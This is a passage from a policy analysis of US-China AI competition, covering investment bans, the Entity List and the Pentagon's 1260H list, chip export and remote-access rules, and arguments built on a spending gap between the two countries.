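### Would the ban slow Chinese developers?

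Officials who support the rules are concerned about the help that American investors provide along with money. In June 2024 Paul Rosen, then a senior Treasury official, spoke of benefits "beyond just capital", MeriTalk reported. A well-known venture firm can help a start-up recruit engineers, find customers and attract other investors. Craig Singleton, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up the development of military capabilities just as technology transfer can.

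This reasoning also explains the exception for listed shares. Someone who buys a few Zhipu shares in Hong Kong usually pays another shareholder, gives Zhipu no advice and gets no seat on its board. But demand from American investors can raise the share price, which makes it cheaper for Zhipu to raise money later. The Congressional Research Service asks whether such exceptions might let Americans contribute to Chinese technology with military uses.

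The strongest objection to a ban on American investment is that Chinese developers can get money elsewhere. DeepSeek had enough willing investors in its second round of 2026 that it could turn some away, and a ban would hardly affect a company in that position. A little-known start-up could find it harder to replace an American investor, but it is also less likely to matter to American security.

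According to Wang's figures, foreign investors had been pulling out of Chinese venture deals for years before the rules existed, so a stricter ban would apply to investment that had already shrunk a great deal.

Gulf investors could replace some of the remaining American money. Prosperity7, the Saudi fund that invested in Zhipu in 2024, isn't bound by the American rules unless an American controls it. However, an American partner at such a fund is barred from knowingly directing a deal that the rules would forbid an American to make. In principle, the rules let Saudi money reach a Chinese developer while keeping out some of the American expertise that worries officials.

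If the danger is the expertise that American investors provide, the objection that Chinese companies can get money elsewhere is weaker, since a provincial guidance fund can't offer the contacts of a Silicon Valley firm. But much of the expertise has already reached China. The managers of HongShan, formerly Sequoia's Chinese business, kept their expertise after the two firms separated. The House committee's documents show that American firms supported Chinese companies, but they don't measure how much difference the support made. The case for the ban therefore depends on a benefit that nobody has measured well, although allowing the investment to continue could do serious harm if officials are right.

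American companies have their own objections. The US-China Business Council (2024) urged the government, before it expands the rules, to consult companies as carefully as it did about the technologies originally covered. Some business groups worry that foreign competitors will take any market share that American companies lose in China. Rhodium Group expects Washington to respond to this concern by pressing its trading partners to adopt similar rules.

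### Europe and China

The European Commission acknowledged in a January 2024 white paper that it knew too little about European investment in sensitive technologies abroad to judge the risks. A year later it began to collect that information, recommending that member states review their companies' investments outside the European Union in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, going back to January 2021. It asked for progress reports by July 2025 and full reports by 30 June 2026.

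The recommendation isn't binding. It didn't ban any investment or require investors to report their deals, so it wouldn't stop a European fund from buying a stake in a Chinese developer that an American fund had to refuse. Governments had to find the deals through voluntary answers, existing records or national laws, so a country that reported few risky investments may have had few or may not have looked hard. The review covers acquisitions and joint ventures as well as venture capital, which could make it broader than the American notices.

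China also limits foreign investment in its technology companies. Since January 2021 it has required a security review before foreigners take control of businesses in important information technology or other key technologies. A small venture stake does not usually give a foreigner control, but officials can still discourage the deal without a formal decision. Chinese companies must notify the government or get its approval to invest overseas in loosely defined sensitive areas, according to the US-China Business Council, and Rhodium Group reports that Beijing is adding to its outbound controls.

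These Chinese restrictions make it harder to judge whether the American rules are working. If a developer's next funding round has no American investors, the American ban may have kept them out, Chinese officials may have objected, or the founder may have preferred domestic money. A notice would show that a deal happened, but neither government publishes a count of abandoned deals.

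## Export controls and blacklists

The Treasury's investment rules limit the money and advice that Americans can give Chinese AI companies. The Commerce Department's export controls limit what those companies can buy. To judge a sale, Commerce needs to know who owns the buyer, who funds it, whom it supplies and where the goods will end up. Company registers help identify the owners and funders, procurement notices help identify the customers, and customs records help trace the goods.

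Some export controls cover products, such as Nvidia's best chips, which nobody may send to China without a licence. Others cover buyers, and the most important list of these is the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Pentagon keeps a separate list under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law, with different tests and consequences.

### How a company reaches the Entity List

The US Commerce Department started the Entity List in 1997 because of concerns about nuclear proliferation. A rule in the Federal Register (2008), the government's official journal, widened the grounds for listing and gave companies a procedure for requesting removal.

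*Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, sets out the procedure for adding companies to the blacklist and removing them. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury makes the decisions. Any of these agencies can propose a change, and the committee reviews the whole list every year. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single agency can keep a company on the list even if all the others want it removed.

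The committee can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This is a much lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the committee doesn't have to publish the facts.

The listing of the model developer Zhipu shows how little the public may learn about why a company is blacklisted. On 16 January 2025, Commerce added Zhipu and nine related companies to its Entity List. It explained the decision in one sentence in the Federal Register (2025), stating that the companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It named no weapon, contract or military customer. Americans now need a licence to sell these companies anything that the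 export regulations cover, and Commerce refuses such licences by default.

Zhipu said it "strongly disagrees" with the decision, according to Report.az's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion in US export control* (2025). Outsiders can't settle the dispute. Commerce may have had procurement records or secret intelligence that it couldn't publish, or it may have inferred military use from Zhipu's research.

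Zhipu kept growing after it was blacklisted. It raised more state money within two months, listed its shares in Hong Kong a year later, and then released the model that leads Epoch AI's cyber index of open-weight models. No one knows whether it would have done even better with free access to American chips.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H requires the Pentagon to publish every year, until the end of 2030, a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. A company can qualify without selling anything to the PLA if certain Chinese state bodies own it or are affiliated with it, or if it contributes to the defence industry through military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations.

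The June 2026 version names 188 entities, 65 of them added since January 2025, according to Cross (2026), in *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List*. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives brief grounds for each:

| Company | Published grounds |
|---|---|
| Alibaba, Baidu | Indirect affiliation with the commission that holds the central government's company shares, and affiliation with the industry ministry |
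| BYD | The same links, plus a presence in or affiliation with a military-civil fusion zone |
| Unitree | Indirect ownership by the asset commission, and state help through the "Little Giant" programme |
| Tencent (on the list since 2025) | Indirect affiliation with the PLA |

The notice gives no details of these affiliations. The industry ministry oversees China's whole technology sector, so most large technology companies could have some link with it. The ministry has also given the label "Little Giant" to thousands of promising specialist firms. If such links are enough to put a company on the list, being on it is weak evidence that the company supplies the armed forces.

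Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) quotes the Pentagon as saying that the PLA gets technology from organisations that only "appear to be civilian". This is a reason to look beyond formal military contracts, but it doesn't establish that Alibaba or Baidu has provided anything to the PLA.

State investment can also become grounds for listing, as Unitree's entry shows, and the notice gives no minimum size for the state's stake. In December 2025, members of Congress asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to the list. China Mobile, which the notice describes as directly owned by the asset commission, has since acquired about 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek. If any indirect state stake counts as ownership, DeepSeek would now meet that part of the test.

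Alibaba said there was no basis for its inclusion, denied being a military company or part of a military-civil fusion strategy, and threatened to sue, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Alibaba and others to list of firms* (2026). Baidu also rejected the label (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*). Companies can submit evidence and ask the Pentagon to reconsider, but an affiliation is hard to disprove when nobody has described it. China's finance ministry barred government buyers from purchasing the products of 46 American companies, which Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) lists as a response to the Pentagon.

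Politics also seems to have affected the list. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a version that dropped the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, then withdrew it within minutes. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* cites a Bloomberg report that the withdrawal followed a call from the White House. According to DLA Piper (2026), the June list was almost identical to the withdrawn version but kept both companies. Their military ties are unlikely to have changed much in four months.

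The Pentagon's list bars companies from Pentagon contracts but doesn't restrict exports to them. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) explains that the president must now report every two years on whether any of these companies belong on a Treasury list that restricts trading in their securities. Meanwhile, Commerce has approved sales of advanced chips to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*.

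### Companies that act through unlisted affiliates

Commerce had to name ten Zhipu companies because a listing has traditionally covered only the named company and branches that are legally part of it. If Zhipu set up an eleventh company, exporters could sell to it until the committee listed it too, unless they knew it would pass the goods on to a listed one.

In September 2025 Commerce tried to close this gap. The Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extends the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own at least half of, directly or indirectly. The rule adds their stakes together, so if one listed company owns 35 per cent of a business and another owns 15 per cent, it covers that business and any company the business owns at least half of.

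Commerce modelled this on the Treasury's sanctions rule, which counts an indirect stake only if it passes through companies that are at least half-owned by sanctioned parties. Counting stakes this way can produce strange results. In the invented example below, a listed company owns shares in four unlisted ones, and the other shareholders are unconnected to it.

| Company | Who owns it | Listed company's economic interest | Covered? |
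|---|---|---|---|
| A | Listed company, 50% | 50% | Yes |
| B | Company A, 50% | 25% | Yes |
| C | Listed company, 49% | 49% | No |
| D | Listed company, 49%; company C, 49% | 73% | No |

The listed company has almost three-quarters of the economic interest in D, 49 per cent directly and 24 per cent through C. But its stake in C is just below the ownership threshold, so C's stake in D doesn't count. The rule therefore doesn't cover D, though it covers B, where the listed company's interest is only a third as large.

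National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) points out that a listed party can run a company through board seats or management rights without triggering the rule's restrictions. The partnership of DeepSeek's investors has this kind of structure, because the company that runs it owns almost none of its capital. If a listed company ran such a partnership, an exporter who checked only ownership percentages would miss that company's control.

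Commerce treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that exporters must investigate. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but not how much, it must determine the share, apply for a licence or find an exemption. Exporters who get the answer wrong can be liable even if they acted in good faith.

To comply, an exporter needs current and exact shareholdings for every company in the chain, because a change from 49 to 50 per cent alters the result. It also needs to recognise listed owners that appear under other names. Chinese registers omit later share transfers in joint-stock companies, and foreigners have lost much of their access to the commercial databases. Commerce nevertheless expected the Entity List changes to produce only 170 more licence applications a year. That seems low, unless exporters would turn away customers whose ownership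 they couldn't establish.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. The United States suspended it in November 2025 in return for China suspending restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). A year later Commerce extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule's text hasn't changed and that the restrictions will return unless Commerce acts again. Commerce had called the old standard inadequate for national security, and no evidence has emerged that listed companies stopped using affiliates.

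### Selling the H20 and H200

Nvidia's H20 chip was weak enough that the company could sell it to China without a licence, until the Trump administration began requiring one in April 2025. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The administration reversed the decision in July and later agreed to take 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

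In April, officials worried about what China could do with Nvidia's H20 chip. In July, though the chip had not changed, they emphasised what Huawei might gain if Nvidia left the market.

Huawei was even more important to the decision on the much faster H200, which President Trump agreed to sell to approved Chinese buyers in December 2025. If Huawei could already supply China, selling the H200 would do less harm to the American lead. Bloomberg reported that officials considered Huawei's best systems comparable with Nvidia's and thought Huawei could make a few million AI chips in 2026. Six months earlier, US officials had estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 in 2025.

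That estimate looks too high, since Epoch expects only about 1.5 million. The case for selling depended on a claim about Chinese production that outsiders couldn't check and that officials had revised sharply within months.

In January 2026 Commerce began to review applications to export H200 chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The House Select Committee on the CCP says the conditions include volume caps, customer screening and independent testing in the United States. The committee opposes the sales, arguing that every H200 uses memory and packaging capacity that American companies need. It also quotes Wei Shaojun, of China's semiconductor industry association, as saying that the purpose of importing chips is "to catch up better".

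Effective customer screening depends on good information about the customers. *The China syndrome* cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to New Matrix, a Chinese company with an empty registered address and ties to a sanctioned private equity fund. A basic check of the address should have raised questions about who would use the chips.

The committee wants Congress to pass the SCALE Act, which would set limits on chip exports according to China's own chip production. The number of chips Nvidia could sell would then depend partly on estimates of Huawei's output. For 2025, those estimates ranged from the officials' 200,000 to Epoch's 800,000, so a limit proportional to production could have been four times as high using Epoch's figure.

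### Renting chips outside China

Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips could still rent them in other countries. The US Commerce Department restricted this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another listed country. A data centre that starts providing such access later also needs permission.

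The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800, and the limit equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750, citing TechCrunch. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance was reportedly deploying in Malaysia total more than 100 times the limit.

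A company renting 750 H100s would stay below the limit and could still repeat DeepSeek's published training run for V3 in about five months, compared with the two months DeepSeek took. It could also rent more H100s at other data centres, as long as the data centres were not linked.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips after the controls on China tightened. Based on this evidence, the new rule requires licences for shipments to these four countries and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report their shipments. High imports are good evidence of a regional data-centre boom, but they don't show how much of the computing Chinese customers use. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies a quarter of China's compute, while ChinaTalk puts it at about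 a fifth.

Politics probably also affected the timing. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January by 369 votes to 22, but Commerce acted only in November, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a scandal involving the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (he has since returned).

The rule faces legal doubts. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce used to advise that export regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and that it had supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Commerce now claims that a 2023 rule already prohibited the practice, which most companies had understood to be legal.

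Enforcement will again depend on ownership records. Suppliers must ask data centres whether their customers have Chinese owners. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. A start-up that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore might avoid the restriction if it had no Chinese parent and didn't train models for Chinese companies.

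### Do the controls work?

Chinese companies have repeatedly complained of chip shortages. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that it would spend less on capital equipment that year than it had planned, because of the supply of AI chips. High black-market prices suggest that the shortage is real, though companies may exaggerate it to excuse weak results.

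Tencent's statement also matters for interpreting spending figures, because low capital expenditure in China can result from the controls and doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese companies are unwilling to invest.

A rough calculation gives some idea of the loss. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance could buy freely, and spent half of their expected $102 billion of investment in 2026 on Nvidia B300s at $40,000 each, they would get nearly 1.3 million chips, equivalent to roughly 3 million H100s. That is more than three times the computing power of Huawei's expected output for the year. But Nvidia might not have had that many to spare, and the companies might have spent a different amount.

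Critics argue that the controls have pushed China into building its own chip industry, but China was already committed to doing so. The first phase of its Big Fund had about 139 billion yuan of capital in 2014, and the second had 204 billion in 2019, an increase of 47 per cent. The third phase, launched in 2024 after the main American chip controls, has 344 billion, an increase of 69 per cent. The controls may have caused some of the additional growth. However, the earlier increase is hard to treat as a baseline because it followed American sanctions on the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei.

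Purchases of chipmaking equipment are similarly ambiguous. According to the House Select Committee, China's share of the Dutch manufacturer ASML's sales of one important type of machine rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. The committee concludes that the controls left too much equipment for sale. A critic could conclude that the controls frightened Chinese companies into stockpiling machines they would otherwise have bought later or not at all.

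Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. Supporters assume Chinese developers would have millions more Nvidia chips and better models, while opponents assume Huawei would have fewer customers, less state money and little reason to improve. Both could be right, because the controls could reduce China's computing power now but increase it in ten years.

The short-term effect is easier to judge where China has no substitute. The United States and the Netherlands have kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and the committee says that China still can't make 5-nanometre chips at scale. Chinese manufacturers would almost certainly have bought these machines if they could have.

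Evidence from the H20 also weakens the claim that blocking Nvidia's sales to China helps Huawei quickly. Huawei overtook Nvidia in China after the controls interrupted H20 sales, but it could have done so just because Nvidia sold less. If a memory shortage limits Huawei's production, as Epoch believes, blocking Nvidia gives Huawei more customers than it can supply, and allowing Nvidia to sell H200s there would take few orders from Huawei in the near future.

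In the longer term, the additional revenue could help Huawei and its suppliers overcome the shortage. Beijing can provide some of that revenue itself by restricting purchases of American chips, as it has already done, so allowing exports wouldn't necessarily return the market to Nvidia. A rapid increase in China's own production of high-bandwidth memory would make the controls much less effective, though it would still be unclear whether the controls had caused the increase.

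## Industrial strategy and the argument from a spending gap

Governments use export controls to slow a rival's AI development and industrial strategy to speed up their own. Politicians often defend the cost of industrial strategy with figures about the rival. The usual argument is that the United States must spend more on AI because China outspends it. Europeans make a similar argument about the United States.

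The argument from a spending gap depends on three premises. The two figures must measure the same kind of spending, extra spending must increase capability, and the rival must not respond by spending enough to cancel the gain.

### Are the figures comparable?

Even a careful paper can contain figures that support quite different conclusions about the spending gap. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, puts 2025 capital expenditure at $350 billion or more for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, and at less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. A footnote adds a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China. The American lead is almost nine to one by the first Chinese figure and less than four to one by the second. Luong's list of cloud providers doesn't include ByteDance, which may explain part of the difference.

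Mistaken figures also reach policymakers. When Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026, he put China's national venture capital fund at $138 billion, the same tenfold overstatement that appeared in the press.

Announcements can inflate American totals too. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), former White House official R. David Edelman said that American companies announce a huge number of data centres, but that far fewer are on their way to completion. A Chinese analyst who added up the announcements would overestimate the American effort.

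A government also needs to check that the gap is in the kind of spending it plans to increase. If American companies build far more data centres than Chinese companies do, but the US government funds less basic research than China's does, subsidising data centres won't help the researchers.

### Does money buy capability?

Extra money buys some capability, but the return varies. In 2025 the American company xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 33 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Yet NIST and Epoch measure the lag between American and Chinese models in months. Luong argues that each generation of models needs more compute for smaller gains, and that small models can match large ones on particular tasks. This weakens the case for matching a rival dollar for dollar, though the leader's spending may still be worthwhile, since a few months' lead could matter a great deal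 in cyber operations.

China has subsidised chips for much longer than large AI models. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from a Washington think tank, puts SMIC about five years behind Taiwan's TSMC. It quotes an industry analyst, G. Dan Hutcheson, who says Chinese companies were two generations behind in 2024, as they had been five and ten years earlier. The subsidies therefore haven't closed the gap. But TSMC kept advancing, so SMIC had to advance about as fast to stay two generations behind, and for the second half of that period it did so without the best Dutch chipmaking machines.

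Researchers at CNAS concluded that investing heavily in a chip industry has rarely worked by itself. Governments that succeeded usually invested in skilled workers and pushed their companies to sell abroad.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, found that China far outspent the United States on chip policy between 2014 and 2023. Chinese companies still have only about 4.5 per cent of the world chip market, according to Index.vn, while American companies have more than half. The spending comparison omits much of the recent American subsidy money and the third phase of China's Big Fund, so it is a poor guide to what the two governments spend now.

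### Will the rival respond?

Suppose that each government spends an extra 50 cents for every extra dollar the other spends. The United States then decides to spend $30 billion more, whatever China does. If ΔU and ΔC are the eventual increases in American and Chinese spending, in billions of dollars, then

ΔU = 30 + 0.5ΔC and ΔC = 0.5ΔU.

The solution is ΔU = 40 and ΔC = 20, so the United States spends $40 billion more but gains only $20 billion on China.

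An overestimate can have the same effect. If American officials overestimate Chinese spending by $60 billion, they will add $30 billion in response. Once the two governments have responded to each other's increases, the United States will again end up spending $40 billion more and China $20 billion more, a third of the amount that American officials had wrongly attributed to it.

Nobody knows how strongly either government responds. China can't easily match American spending on the best chips while export controls limit what it can buy, so the United States may keep more of the gain there. But China can also respond by making its own chips. Chan argues that American technology controls, introduced under Trump and then Biden, made a self-sufficient chip industry a much higher priority in Beijing. Chinese chips made up 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone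 had 90 per cent or more before 2023. China was responding to export controls, though, so this doesn't show how it would react to higher American spending.

### The 2021 commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, led the 15-member commission. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) claimed that even large technology companies could not be expected to compete with China's resources. The final report kept the claim, according to the Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy* (2021).

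NSCAI wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the official summary of the relevant chapter, justifies this figure by comparing it with federal spending on biomedical research. The summary mentions China's "state directed AI progress" but gives no Chinese spending figure.

The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for AI research "a modest down payment", apparently adding the two yearly targets. They compared it with the interstate highways, putting the 1956 commitment at $10 billion, or $96 billion in 2021 money, but the 1956 law authorised about $25 billion.

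The commission therefore cited China to argue that spending was urgent, but took its benchmarks from the United States. Matching Chinese public research spending would have cost far less than $40 billion. Georgetown's estimate of that spending for 2018, including defence, was $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, so $40 billion was roughly five to 20 times as much. Chinese spending had probably grown by 2021, and the commission wanted to be ahead of China, not just match it, but that goal doesn't explain why $40 billion was the right figure.

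The commission's claim about company resources now looks wrong, at least for AI infrastructure. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about three times what the China Finance 40 Forum team estimated for all Chinese AI spending. The commission also had a better argument, which didn't depend on China. It warned that companies were concentrating research on machine learning with commercial uses and said public money could support other approaches.

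Congress did not follow the proposed schedule. Peterson (2021), of the American Institute of Physics, noted that the target was well above the funding levels in an AI law that Congress had just passed. Federal Budget IQ (2021), a budget consultancy, put the commission's requests at more than $170 billion over several years and advised readers to treat them as aspirational. In the mid-2020s, the federal government was still spending only a few billion dollars a year on non-defence AI research.

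### The chip subsidies

The commission had more success with chips. It wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chip manufacturing, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). Schmidt and Work estimated that reviving American production would take perhaps $35 billion in federal money. In August 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion for manufacturing, plus research money and a 25 per cent tax credit.

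Supporters of the subsidies relied heavily on a 2020 study by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association. It found that the US share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent. It also estimated that building and running a new factory for ten years cost about 30 per cent more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and attributed 40 to 70 per cent of the difference to government incentives.

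These cost estimates were more useful than a comparison of national totals, because they indicated how much help a factory would need to compete. But the industry had helped produce the study and stood to receive the subsidies. The cheaper locations were also mostly American partners. Schmidt and Work were most worried that one Taiwanese plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. That danger would have existed even if China had spent nothing on its own chip industry.

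In August 2025 the Trump administration converted grants promised to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. This brought American policy closer to that of China's guidance funds, which buy shares in companies.

### Europe's 200 billion euros

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced the InvestAI plan in Paris in February 2025. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had presented Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. Von der Leyen argued that Europe could still compete because the AI race was far from over.

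The evidence behind European concern came largely from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness. It stated that American companies received 61 per cent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 per cent and EU companies 6 per cent. These are shares of private investment, so they don't show how much public money Europe needed.

InvestAI aimed to mobilise 200 billion euros, including a 20 billion euro fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Private investors had said they would provide 150 billion over five years, and the European Commission promised to add 50 billion. The Commission said its first contributions would come from existing EU programmes. Comparing the 200 billion euros with Stargate's $500 billion therefore meant comparing announced amounts rather than actual spending.

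European start-ups could still struggle to raise money after the data centres opened. Cheaper computing would reduce their costs, but it wouldn't give them investors or customers.

### American and Chinese policy since 2025

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 contrasted stagnant American energy capacity with China's rapid grid expansion, rather than comparing AI budgets. It recommended faster permits for power and data centres. In November the president signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which brings together universities, companies and 17 national laboratories to use AI in science. The order described the country as being in a race for technological dominance.

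American officials have used the AI race with China to justify policy both when they think the United States is ahead and when they fear it could fall behind. The Brookings podcast includes clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China was "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warning that the United States must not lose the "AI arms race". The host, Ryan Hass, said the administration often cites the race to explain its drive for more energy and less regulation. Edelman called this largely a rationalisation after the fact. If he is right, better figures on Chinese spending would do little to change these policies.

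ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* also draws a pessimistic conclusion from a large American lead. It puts investment in AI companies between 2014 and 2024 at $605 billion in the United States and $86 billion in China, but calls it only a matter of time before China catches up. It recommends more federal funding and more private research. China could well catch up while spending less, but if so, the spending gap can't be the reason for the United States to spend more.

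Chinese analysts make the same comparison. The China Finance 40 Forum team used a broader measure of spending to argue that the gap was smaller than it looked. Baidu's chief executive, whom Luong quotes, conceded that China probably could not match what Google and OpenAI invest in training, but saw an advantage in being "closer to the applications". In September 2025 the mathematician Weinan E argued that further progress would depend more on good data than on larger models.

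Chinese policy also emphasises uses of AI. The "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027. However, China does try to match the United States in chips. According to Chan, its latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls. China was responding more to the technology that Washington withheld than to the amount it spent.

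### The missile gap

The classic example of an inflated threat is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Analysts couldn't see how many missiles the Soviets had built, so they based the estimate on how many Soviet factories could produce. The Air Force, which would operate most of America's missiles, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

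Satellite photographs helped settle the question in September 1961, when the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy had already expanded the American programme, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union then built even more. Its leaders had other reasons to do so, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, but the American build-up probably encouraged them.

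Estimates that infer Huawei's chip output from SMIC's factory capacity carry a similar risk. People who raise the alarm can also benefit from the response. The NSCAI's members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which could expect to sell the government more AI services. That is a good reason to check their figures against other evidence, though it doesn't make their advice wrong.

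### The cost of underestimating a rival

Soon after the missile gap, analysts made the opposite mistake and underestimated Soviet forces. In 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear force as large as America's. By about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared official forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found in 1974 that most of the forecasts had been too low.

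Edelman cites 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States lost the race partly because it invested too little at the right time. It later built extensive networks, but security officials found that the country relied on foreign hardware. Chip factories also take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of a threat may act too late.

Those who favour spending more argue that overestimating a rival wastes some money, while underestimating it could cost far more. Suppose officials see a 10 per cent chance of a $1 trillion loss. Spending $40 billion would be worthwhile if it halved that chance, because the expected loss would fall by $50 billion. If it cut the chance only to 9 per cent, the expected loss would fall by $10 billion, which is less than the amount spent.

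The case for spending as insurance depends as much on whether the programme works as on how dangerous the rival is. It is therefore strongest where the weakness is specific and the remedy is known, as with dependence on one Taiwanese plant. It is much weaker for a general increase in AI spending, because a large enough imagined loss can make almost any budget look reasonable.

### Are the two countries in the same race?

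Chan and Luong both think that comparing frontier spending misses much of what China is trying to do. Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026) argues that Chinese developers are competing in other ways. In his testimony, he names efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. The robot maker Unitree, for example, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. An interview published by Harvard Kennedy School's Rajawali Institute makes the related argument that the spread of AI through the economy matters more in the end than model performance.

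Luong describes two processes that could reinforce each other. In the first, Chinese companies release open-weight models, other developers adapt them, and the original companies learn from the results. By the end of 2025, developers had made more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. In the second, factories use small models adapted to particular jobs and improve them with data from that use. These models need much less computing power than frontier models, so controls on advanced chips do little to stop the second process.

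The sums involved can be tiny. One factory in Guangdong used AI to inspect its products and saved just over 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. Thousands of similar projects could matter to the economy but would add up to very little compared with the cost of a large data centre.

Luong's own figures show the United States ahead on several measures of adoption as well as investment:

| Measure | United States | China |
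|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies, 2025 | At least $350 billion | Less than $40 billion |
| Open models in Epoch AI's database by 2025 | 622 | 337 |
| People using AI, second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 16.3% |
| Visits to the leading chatbot site, December 2025 | 5.7 billion | 451 million |

The figures for people using AI come from Microsoft, whose coverage of China was weaker. None of these measures shows how many factories use AI or how much they gain from it, so they don't refute the argument about manufacturing. But they give reason to doubt that China already leads in AI adoption overall. China's advantage in data is also uncertain. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data were fragmented and that this was a leading obstacle to better models.

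China's priorities may also partly reflect a shortage of chips. Luong leaves open whether they are a real preference or an adaptation to the shortage, and Chan thinks both played a part. If the shortage is the main reason, Chinese companies might spend much more on frontier models as soon as they could buy the chips.

The two countries can have different priorities and still compete. Chan's *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* calls AI a contest between nations over global power. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes the two as "neck-and-neck", with the leader depending on the technology. A country can lead in training large models and trail in making robots, and a single spending total would not show this.

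Luong also suggests that Congress consider extending the Genesis Mission's approach to manufacturing and logistics. Such a programme could be worthwhile, but an adoption gap is no better a reason for it than a spending gap unless someone shows where American factories are behind and how public money would help.
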